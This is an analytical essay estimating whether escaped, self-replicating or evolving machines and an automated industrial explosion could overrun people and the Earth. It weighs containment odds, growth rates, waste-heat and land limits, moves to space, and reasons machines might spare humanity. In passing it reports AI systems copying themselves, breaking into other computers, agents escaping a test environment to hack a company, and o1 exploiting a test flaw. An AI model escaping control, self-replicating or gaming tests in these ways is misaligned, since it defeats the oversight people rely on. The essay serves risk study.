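Containment can still work if some machines escape, as long as each escaped machine makes fewer than one copy of itself, on average, before inspectors destroy it. An epidemic can die out in the same way, when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If each machine, including the copies, makes an average of 0.7 copies, the line dies out after about 3.3 machines, counting the first. If the average is 1.4, each escape has a 29% chance of starting a line that keeps growing, assuming steady rates of copying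 and destruction. Ten escapes would then make such a line about 97% likely.

Supporters also argue that inspection favours machines that can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This is a serious problem in large populations, but small ones produce few variants. If one copy in 10,000 could evade the inspectors by chance, and each escape led to 2.3 copies, it would take more than 4,000 escapes on average to produce the first such machine. An escaped AI that deliberately redesigned its copies could produce one much sooner.

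Another commenter suggests that an AI that cared about people would realize it was going to become dangerous and shut itself down first. A supporter of the theory replies that the AI might have other goals, such as its own future, and carry on. That is possible, but this reply weakens the theory, which is supposed to apply whatever the AI values. The theory also covers only self-sufficient machines, so an AI could take the less drastic step of leaving some essential part of chip production in human hands.

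### How long is "eventually"?

Landry estimates that machine evolution would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen expects machine evolution to be fast, partly because factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, while people take decades to reproduce, and partly because it could reuse existing software and factories. These reasons suggest that new machine designs would spread quickly, but the planet may still take a long time to change.

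The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses up nearly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the oxygen would last about 30,000 years, even if plants replaced none of it. To remove a quarter of it in 500 years, machines would have to consume it about 16 times as fast as fossil fuels do now, and would need enough fuel, metal or other material to combine with it. Machines could poison rivers or cover farmland much sooner, so people might starve long before oxygen ran low.

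Even if a fatal loss of control is certain to happen eventually, it may be very far off. At a constant risk of 1% a year, there would be an even chance of it happening within about 69 years. At one in a million a year, an even chance would take about 693,000 years. If the annual risk falls fast enough, a fatal loss of control is no longer certain. For example, if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every 50 years, the total chance over all future time would be about 52%.

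Petillo says the arguments he summarises do not depend on infinite time. Another supporter in the same discussion says nobody could ever assume that the number of relevant unknowns would fall, because the AI keeps learning and changing. That may be true, but nobody has measured it, and without an estimate of the yearly risk the theory gives no sound basis for predicting a date.

### Can today's AI evolve?

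Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), also expects evolution to turn AI against people, but his argument does not depend on what hardware needs. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and drop those that compete badly. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses examples from nature, such as lions that kill cubs and viruses that evolve to evade the body's defences, to support the idea that selection rewards selfishness.

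Hendrycks points out that car designs and legal systems meet the three conditions too. Cars have become safer over the decades, largely because buyers and regulators wanted safer cars. Meeting the conditions therefore means that selection is happening, but doesn't determine which traits it will favour. Unlike Landry, Hendrycks thinks people can counteract the pressure.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. Dog breeders don't let aggressive dogs breed, so dogs have evolved to be friendly. Cats are less thoroughly domesticated because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates, as Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out. Today's AI systems are like dogs in that people decide which ones to copy and which to delete. But in *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept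 that AI could gravely endanger human societies if it "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction. In its "breeder" scenarios people choose which systems reproduce, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios selection happens in an open environment that nobody controls. The three researchers worry that AI could evolve quickly, because systems could pass on what they learn and improve their own designs instead of waiting for helpful chance mutations. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

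Boudry replied that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding AI can go wrong, because people can test only how a complex AI behaves and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. An AI that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail about three times per million uses. At a billion uses a day, that would mean about 3,000 failures every day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a flawed AI model can do more harm than a dangerous dog because it can run on millions of computers at once.

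Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve. In a comment under Boudry's post, a reader mentions a more recent case, from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents that can do this might also be able to spread, but they would evolve only if their copies survived, differed from one another and passed on the differences.

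| Condition | Does AI meet it in October 2026? |
|---|---|
| Systems differ | Yes |
| New systems inherit traits from old ones | Yes, mostly because developers reuse code, data and trained models |
| Some variants spread faster than others | Yes, but mostly because people choose them |
| Software reproduces without human help | In some experiments |
| Machines make all their own hardware and energy | No |

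Hendrycks's argument requires only the first three conditions, while substrate-needs convergence requires all five. Intelligence is not one of the five conditions. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that even a simple robot could cause widespread harm if it could produce its own replacements, as zebra mussels do when they invade new waters.

Boudry is somewhat reassured that computer viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. The comparison is limited, because people write the viruses and, as far as Hossaini knows, viruses do not mutate spontaneously. Boudry also observes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, and self-sufficient machines would not need people. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg suggest that people and AI could come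 to depend on each other so closely that selection would act on the pair as a unit, favouring partnerships in which both did well. This idea is more hopeful but has the same limit, because it requires machines that need people.

Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about timing but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. To tell when a system is close to evolving by itself, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators check whether it can copy itself, keep changes, generate new variants, face selection and act on the outside world. Their proposed rules would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require developers to record each system's ancestry.

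## How fast could machine industry grow before the Earth limits it?

How soon machines could change the planet depends on how fast their industry can grow. Today, new factories need workers, who take about two decades to raise. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, factories could multiply without waiting for people. This might lead to accelerating growth, which researchers call an "industrial explosion." Some think industry could double every year. It could double only about six times before either its heat or its land use became severe.

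### From human hands to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, wearing cameras and microphones, while AI tells each of them what to do next and plans whole factories. Forethought guesses that better work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would raise output about tenfold, but they happen only once because there is a limit to how well people can work.

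Robots then replace the workers. A large set of factories can reproduce as a whole by making parts for one another's machines, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small organisms generally multiply faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Forethought suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. These examples show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are weak evidence about factories, because a fruit fly feeds on ready-made sugar and protein, while machine industry has to start from rock and produce computer chips.

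Forethought estimates the speed of the robot stage in two ways, the first based on factory output. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, their stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought assumes that AI management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

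The other estimate starts with how quickly a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But more robots require more factories, which take one to two years to build. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one to two years, then shortens it to about one year because AI would also replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

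Both results depend on adjustments that are little more than guesses, and elsewhere the same note gives "a few years". The robot calculation also values the work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. However, Forethought expects growth to speed up with experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first doubling in robots took a year, nine doublings would take just over five years.

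### What American industry buys from itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data and reaches a similar figure. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment each industry holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into expansion.

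Suppose machines are the only product, and $100 worth of them makes $70 worth of new machines a year while $10 worth wears out. The stock grows at a rate of 60% a year, and if new machines start work at once, it doubles in about 14 months. Binder uses a method from John von Neumann to calculate the growth rate for hundreds of industries together, so that none runs short of what it needs from the others.

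His technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, gives a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, so industry would double in under 11 months. At today's pace, doubling would take about 15 months. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, construction delays lower the emergency rate to between 0.63 and 0.68, but industry would still double in about a year.

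The US economy grows much more slowly than this today because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, most of the rest replaces things that have worn out, and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An automated economy wouldn't need those workers and could reinvest far more of its output. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

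The economy would first have to shift production from consumer goods to machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, energy production takes roughly four to five years to double for the first time after full automation, and about half as long to double again. The paper's model has a single planner who always makes the best investment for growth. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same equipment, so growth would probably start more slowly.

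Binder calls his figures conservative because he assumes no inventions beyond full automation. But full automation is a large exception, because machines have to be able to do all the work in mines, power stations and factories before any of these growth rates apply.

### Mines, permits, power and the last human jobs

Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost as miners use up the best ores would have little effect on the total. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, which would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Rare metals could also be an obstacle. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* calculates that getting today's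 supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both, but gold matters in electronics.

Another reader expects chip production to be the bottleneck, since it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he acknowledges that he hasn't studied them in detail. Their small share of the cost is only partly reassuring, because robots can't work without chips, so a shortage could still limit growth.

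Waiting for permits could slow growth more than construction does. Binder thinks round-the-clock robot crews could finish large structures in three to six months, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but many projects wait years for permission. In a simple model where an investment uses up materials at once but produces nothing for L years, the annual growth rate r satisfies r = 0.79e^(−rL). A five-year delay cuts r from 0.79 to 0.24, so industry takes almost three years to double. Builders could avoid much of this delay by applying early, but their applications could still be refused.

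Binder expects that some country would eventually allow robot industry, because doing so would soon make it much richer than its neighbours. But that country might run out of room. Solar farms that averaged 10 watts per square metre and covered all of Spain would produce about 5 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), a quarter of the world's current energy use. To grow much further, a country of that size would need other sources of power or land outside its borders.

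Power stations are slow to multiply because they need so much equipment for what they produce. Binder finds that without fossil fuels, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. Even this estimate may be optimistic about solar power. Readers objected that four hours of battery storage would not make solar reliable, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive.

Some jobs might also be impossible to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if machines perform some tasks without limit. Binder accepts that this could happen but thinks production could still grow a lot first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move into that task, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects machines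 to master the remaining tasks by then, but if they didn't, growth would stop.

Growth might also stop because people had enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Growth much beyond that would need another reason, such as an arms race or the machines' own goals.

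### Six doublings to two degrees

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as waste heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it to space. Civilisation uses about 20 TW, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight. If nuclear reactors or fossil fuels released heat equal to 1% of this sunlight, or 1,220 TW, it would average about 2.4 watts per square metre over the planet's 510 million square kilometres.

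The surface would warm until the planet radiated the extra heat away. That would take about 0.7 °C of warming if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. These effects would raise the warming to roughly 2 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

Going from 20 TW to 1,220 TW takes about six doublings, which would take six years at one doubling a year or about 180 years at tenfold growth per century (about 2.3% a year). Binder's slow start would lengthen the fast case. If the first doubling took 4.3 years, the second 2.3, and each of the others between one and two, machine industry would take 11 to 15 years after full automation to reach 1,220 TW.

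The table assumes that energy use grows in step with industry and that, as above, each extra watt of heat per square metre raises the temperature by about 0.8 °C. The last two columns are alternatives, one for industry run entirely on nuclear power and the other for industry run entirely on solar farms.

| Doublings from today | Energy use | Years at tenfold growth per century | Warming, if nuclear | Share of the Earth's land, if solar |
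|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0 | 0.03 °C | 1% |
| 3 | 160 TW | 90 | 0.3 °C | 11% |
| 4 | 320 TW | 120 | 0.5 °C | 21% |
| 5 | 640 TW | 150 | 1 °C | 43% |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 180 | 2 °C | 86% |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 210 | 4 °C | More than all of it |

When growth is this fast, the exact limit hardly affects when industry reaches it. A society willing to accept 4 °C of warming instead of 2 °C could double its industry once more, which might take only a year. Halving the energy needed for each product would also allow one more doubling. Tiny machines that doubled every week would reach the limit in six weeks.

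Nobody yet runs a commercial nuclear fusion plant, but if engineers succeed in building one, heat will limit industry on Earth long before fuel does. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that fusing deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater, could release more than twenty million times the energy in all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. At 1,220 TW, that energy would last about 400 million years.

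### Solar power needs land instead

Sunlight that falls on dark ground turns into heat with or without a solar panel. A panel sends part of the energy through a machine first, which then releases it as heat. For this reason, Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe. This is nearly right, but panels add heat wherever they are darker than the ground they cover, because they absorb light that the ground would have reflected back to space.

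Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, consider perfect solar panels that reflect nothing and turn all the light into electricity. On a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight, as the Earth does, such panels would add 30% as much heat as reactors producing the same power. Real panels can add more heat for the same power. Suppose bright desert receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 35% of it. A panel there that reflects 10% absorbs an extra 50 watts but might deliver only 40 watts of electricity. If the panel replaced forest that reflected 15%, it would absorb only 10 watts more, so panels tend to add the least heat in places covered in living things.

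The demand for land would threaten farms and forests well before waste heat became a problem. At 10 watts per square metre, generating 1,220 TW would take 122 million square kilometres of solar farms, about 80% of the Earth's land. After only three doublings, solar farms would cover about as much land as all the world's crops.

With the figures used here, growth of 1.8% a year on renewable energy alone would require solar panels on all land within about 240 years. This is close to the physicist Tom Murphy's independent estimate of 250 to 300 years, cited in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026).

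Denser solar farms and panels floating at sea would help. Doubling the power from each square metre would halve the land needed, but that again allows industry only one more doubling. The same limit on space applies to Forethought's estimate of how many robots the Earth could support. The estimate is based on robots using 5% of all the sunlight reaching the planet, enough for 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each. At 10 watts per square metre, they would need solar farms covering almost twice the area of the Earth's surface, oceans included.

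### When would the planet become uninhabitable?

Two degrees of warming would do serious damage, but people and most other species could survive it. Balbi and Lingam, who study the conditions for life on planets, consider more drastic limits. They assume that a rapid rise of 6 °C would be enough to cause a worldwide collape of biodiversity, and that a rise of 42 °C, to an average of about 57 °C, could make a planet start losing its water. They find that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth.

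In the model, industry reaches the lower limit after its power use doubles about nine times from today's 20 TW, and the higher limit after about twelve doublings. That would take roughly 630 and 840 years at 1% growth a year, or nine and twelve years if power use doubled every year. The model leaves out water vapour, melting ice and other feedbacks, so industry would actually reach the limits sooner. With the 0.8 °C per watt per square metre used in the table, warming reaches 6 °C after fewer than eight doublings.

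The gap between the two limits is dangerous because machine industry that didn't depend on living things could double several more times after ecosystems had collapsed. Chips that work at 85 °C could still run on a planet with an average temperature of 57 °C, although cooling them would be harder.

Balbi and Lingam do not predict that this will happen. A civilisation could stop increasing its energy use, reflect more sunlight, or move its industry into space. Each option requires somebody to act early enough, and yearly doublings would leave very little time.

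Naudé applies the same physics to artificial superintelligence, assuming that it raises economic growth to 35% a year. He calculates how long it would take for waste heat to reach about 220,000 TW, enough to raise the average surface temperature to 100 °C. His paper gives both 26 years and about 30. The 26-year figure uses the growth rate of the economy, but he assumes that energy use grows only 0.9 times as fast, at 31.5% a year, which gives about 30 years.

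Boiling point is an odd test to choose, since people would be dead long before then. At Naudé's growth rate of 35% a year, waste heat would cause about 2 °C of warming after only 13 years. He assumes that rate and does not derive it, so his result is best read as the date that rate would imply.

Nachtrieb and Smith also use 100 °C as their limit. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) reports their calculation that the Earth would reach it in 67 years if energy use grew by about 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' power demand. (Smith works at Blue Origin, a space company that would benefit if industry left the Earth.) But they apply this rate from the start to all the energy people use, although they put AI's share of the world's electricity at only 1.5% in 2024. If only AI's energy use grew at 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use, and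 the limit would be more than a century away.

### A countdown of six and a half years

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give the shortest deadline, warning in their preprint *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that humanity will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. They want to add heat from AI to the nine planetary boundaries, a well-known set of proposed environmental limits, but they mistake one kind of heating for another.

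The calculation starts from the claim that the Earth is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming. Raising the Earth's temperature by one degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The planet is currently gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, because it absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates. At that rate, the remaining 0.3 °C of warming would take 6.5 years.

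Greenhouse gases are the main cause of this gain, although Zhu and Zhu describe it as waste heat that has not escaped. Human energy use releases only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, or 3% of the imbalance. Balbi and Lingam put the warming effect of greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times that of waste heat. At today's 20 TW, waste heat alone would take about 225 years to supply the energy in Zhu and Zhu's calculation. Zhu and Zhu themselves acknowledge that carbon emissions drive the imbalance and that AI's heat is minor.

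It also assumes that the global ecosystem collapses at 1.5 °C of warming, but the calculation doesn't show that all ecosystems would fail together at that point. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because the risks grow as the planet warms, and warming below that level is already damaging some ecosystems.

Zhu and Zhu add that heat from unrestrained AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. That would require AI to release heat at an average of 200 to 430 TW over those years, 10 to 20 times the rate at which people use energy today.

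## Why might machines spare people and wild nature?

Even if machine industry could fill the planet, it might leave much of it alone. Machines might need living things, prefer to work in space, or lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth. They might also have values or obey laws that protect people and habitats.

### Life as a cooling system

Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from his book *Novacene*, argues that electronic beings will need the organic world to keep the Earth cool. His Gaia hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. The Sun gives off about 20% more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago, according to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, and plants on land and in the sea have helped to offset this by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock expects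 no war between machines and people, because each side needs the other. He thinks the machines would see people much as people see plants, as living things that perceive and act extraordinarily slowly. They might exhibit live humans, as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants.

Machines could, however, cool the planet without organisms. Appleyard's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* describes Daisyworld, a computer model that Lovelock built with Andrew Watson in 1983. White daisies spread when the model planet warms, and cool it by reflecting sunlight. White sheeting would have the same effect. On desert that receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, a cover that reflected 80% of it instead of 35% would send back another 90 watts. If clouds and air didn't stop any of the reflected light, covering about 14 million square kilometres, or 9% of the Earth's land, would reduce the sunlight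 the planet absorbs by roughly 1% and cool it by about 2 °C. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years, so the cover would offset roughly 100 million years of brightening.

Destroying the biosphere could warm the planet. Plants and soils hold more than 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, over twice as much as the air. If half of this carbon reached the air and stayed there, carbon dioxide levels would double and the planet would warm by about 3 °C. Machines that wanted a cool Earth would therefore have a reason not to clear forests carelessly. But they could bury the wood, and plankton and a few fast-growing crops might absorb carbon just as well as a rainforest. Lovelock's argument gives machines a much stronger reason to preserve photosynthesis than to preserve people or elephants.

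Lovelock said only that machines would need organic life "initially at least". In *Novacene* he says electronic light collectors might replace plants, which would reduce the oxygen in the air, and he wonders why machines would stay on Earth at all. According to Appleyard, he expects the whole era to last about a century. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Powell (2019) reports that Lovelock expects machines eventually to remake the planet to suit themselves, quite possibly making it deadly for people.

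### Would machines rather live in space?

Ugo Bardi suggests in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, that people and AIs could coexist by living in different places. He starts with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with the same food, and one of them died out. But two species that depend on the same scarce resource can both survive if they live apart. Trees, for example, shade out grass in the lowlands, but grass grows above the treeline, where trees cannot. Bardi thinks people and AIs will at first compete for land, since AIs need solar panels and people need crops. The two could then separate as AIs move into space, where sunlight is stronger and never stops.

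Bardi estimates that 30–40% of ice-free land, mostly cloudy or far from the equator, is poor for solar panels but decent for people. Machines might keep some sunny regions to power their mines. People would still be marginal in this gentle future. They would live outside those regions in smaller numbers, with little metal beyond what they could recycle from old cities, and perhaps with only farming to support them.

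Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, also sees no reason for AI to compete for the Earth. He thinks it works best in a cold vacuum, away from water. A vacuum is less convenient than he suggests, because a machine there can lose heat only by radiating it. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that cooling one megawatt of computing takes about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of panel. This is probably not a barrier, since Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts cooling equipment at only 2–5% of an orbital data centre's total cost.

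Bardi's treeline is also less sharp than a real one, because trees cannot grow above a real treeline, while solar panels still work under clouds but produce less. Suppose power sells for $95 per MWh, $50 more than it costs to produce on sunny land, and a cloudy hectare produces half as much as a sunny one from the same panels. A solar company could still pay about $2,190 a year in rent for the cloudy hectare. Grain grown there would have to sell for about $580 a tonne to match that rent, compared with $8,900 on sunny land, so feeding people would be much easier in cloudy regions. Wild forest earns no rent, so clouds alone would not protect it.

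### What has reached orbit so far

Moving industry to space can relieve the pressure on the Earth only if it happens in time, and in late 2026 only small experiments have begun. Google's first test satellite for this purpose went up on 1 October (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). At the end of the month, Beals reported the first AI response from a data-centre-class Google chip in orbit (2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The satellite carries four such chips and generates up to one kilowatt, but it can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit*).

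Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027. It has also hired the rocket company Blue Origin to launch satellites that each hold about one data-centre rack, starting in early 2029 (Engadget, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*, 2026). Nvidia and SpaceX plan to launch a 500-kilogram space computer in 2027 (UNN, *Nvidia and SpaceX are preparing to send a supercomputer into space*, 2026).

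SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the American Astronomical Society and others, as the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports. Each would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). SpaceX must start by November 2033, launch 100,000 satellites by November 2035, and launch half the full number by November 2038. Only about 17,000 satellites of any kind are in orbit now, and operators sometimes request more than they mean to launch, according to HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026).

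Most of these plans depend on cheaper rockets. Launching a kilogram now costs roughly $1,500, and Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost the same as those on the ground if launches fell to about $100 per kilogram. Google estimates that they could become feasible around 2035 if the price fell to $200, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* Forethought expects no meaningful share of computing to be in orbit before 2030, but finds it credible that most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. Its forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy first.

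In Forethought's slow scenario, about 1,095 launches put 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit during 2031, one five-thousandth of the 20 terawatts that people use today. If the orbital total then doubled every year, it would reach 20 terawatts in just over 12 years. Industry on the ground, which starts much larger, would reach its heat or land limits in about six years at the same growth rate.

At the same power per launch, sending up 20 TW entirely from Earth would take about 5.5 million launches, each burning some 4,500 tonnes of propellant. Machines could avoid most of this by building with silicon and aluminium from the Moon, but the first lunar factories would have to come from Earth. The appeal of space therefore does little to protect forests during the early years of rapid growth, when they would be in most danger. Even later, some machines could stay and keep expanding on Earth, because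 land there would still have value.

Restrictions on the ground could lead data centres to move to orbit sooner. Voters in ten American states backed limits on data-centre development on 3 November 2026, and satellite executives told Broadband Breakfast that the votes strengthened the case for putting data centres in orbit.

### One part in two billion

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Once machines could collect the rest, leaving the Earth its share would hardly reduce their energy supply. Some people who favour rapid AI development conclude from this that superintelligent machines would leave the planet alone.

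Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that machines would need a reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so took little of their energy. If they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would lose a little energy by leaving a gap that let light through to the Earth. He compares this light to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, who owns the luxury goods company LVMH. The $77 is the same share of Arnault's fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light, and he will not send it to a stranger merely because he can afford to.

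Trade would not necessarily give machines a reason to spare people. People could offer work in exchange for sunlight, but machines would gain only if that work was worth more to them than their own best use of the light. Comparative advantage would not protect people, because it presupposes that both sides continue to exist.

This reply assumes that at least some machines always want more energy. Yudkowsky argues that companies would select for such machines. If an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a security test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model used a flaw in the test system to start the program itself and read out the answer. This is good evidence of persistence, but a persistent machine need not have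 unlimited wants. A stronger point is that an AI content with little might still build a successor that wants more, if that were the easiest way to get its work done.

The argument that sparing the Earth would take little from the machines also has a problem with timing. The Earth's sunlight, about 174,000 TW, would fall to 1% of the machines' energy supply only after their energy use had doubled about 20 times from today's level. On Earth, heat or land becomes a severe limit after about six doublings. Between those points, sparing the planet would greatly limit any machines that had not yet built much in space. A patient civilisation might accept a delay of a few decades, since the Sun has billions of years left, but machines racing against rivals might not.

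Machines might want the Earth's rock and metal as well as its sunlight. The Earth contains about half the solid material in the inner solar system, so a civilisation short of such material would give up much more by leaving it alone than one that wanted only sunlight. The essay *on eating the sun* considers using the Sun itself as raw material for computers, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Keeping the Sun intact for the Earth's sake would then mean giving up almost all the matter within reach, but machines could instead keep the Earth alive with artificial light, using about as much energy as the sunlight it receives now.

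People also need much less than the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts could keep everyone alive. But the twentieth of a hectare that feeds one adult on grain receives about 100 kilowatts of sunlight, a thousand times what the body uses. A machine that kept people alive with as few resources as possible would therefore make their food in factories and would not need farms or forests.

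### Machines that care

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people could easily preserve them, but he doesn't believe that anyone can build one with today's methods. If somebody could, even a slight concern for people might be enough for the AI to leave the Earth its sunlight, which is only about one part in two billion of the sun's output. Such a slight concern saves people in the Centre for Future Generations' "Loss of control" ending.

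However, an AI that cares slightly about people and nature could easily preserve the wrong things. In *AI 2027*, the machines keep genomes, brain scans and engineered creatures that approve of the machines' work, all of which take up much less room than free people and wild animals. To protect both, an AI would have to value people who run their own lives, and value ecosystems for more than their usefulness to people.

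That concern would also have to survive every redesign. If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of losing it, and nothing restored it, there would be about a 37% chance that it lasted through 100 generations. Machines that redesigned themselves monthly would reach that point in just over eight years. Older systems could check newer ones and correct some of the losses, but only if they remained powerful enough.

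Bardi is confident that AIs will be merciful, and he thinks superior minds have to be. He appeals to Shakespeare, the Koran and the Hain, an ancient civilisation in Ursula Le Guin's novels that has learned restraint from its own catastrophes. These are good descriptions of how the powerful should behave, but they give no reason to expect machines to behave that way. Bardi calls this part of his essay highly speculative.

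### Reserves and the laws behind them

Laws could protect people and habitats from machines that did not care about them. Reserving half the Earth's land would reduce the space for solar farms from 149 million square kilometres to about 75 million. At 10 watts per square metre, industry could still generate about 745 TW, or 37 times as much as people use today. Industry would run out of land one doubling earlier, which at the fastest growth rates is about a year.

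The law would have to limit the total heat and pollution that industry produced, as well as set a boundary on the ground, because heat and polluted air would cross that boundary.

A reserve for people might leave little room for wildlife. If everyone now alive moved into an area the size of North America, like the safe zones in "Loss of control", that area would be about as crowded as Japan, which imports more than half of its food. People there would need most of the good land for crops unless machines supplied their food. Protecting both people and wild nature would probably take separate areas, and someone would have to defend the wild areas from hungry people as well as from machines.

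Any such law needs an authority that can inspect and stop every powerful machine, including the government's own. A single world authority, such as Bostrom's "singleton", could do this, but it could also abolish the reserve if its aims changed. An agreement among several powers would be harder for any one of them to cancel but also harder to enforce. Forethought warns that AI developers might exploit uncertainty about which country's rules apply in orbit, so the agreement would have to cover space too.

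If people kept real political power, they would probably vote for protection. One reader of *on eating the sun* argues that most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, so even a vaguely democratic system would preserve the Sun for them. This seems right, but it assumes people still have the influence that gradual disempowerment would take away.

### Those who welcome successors

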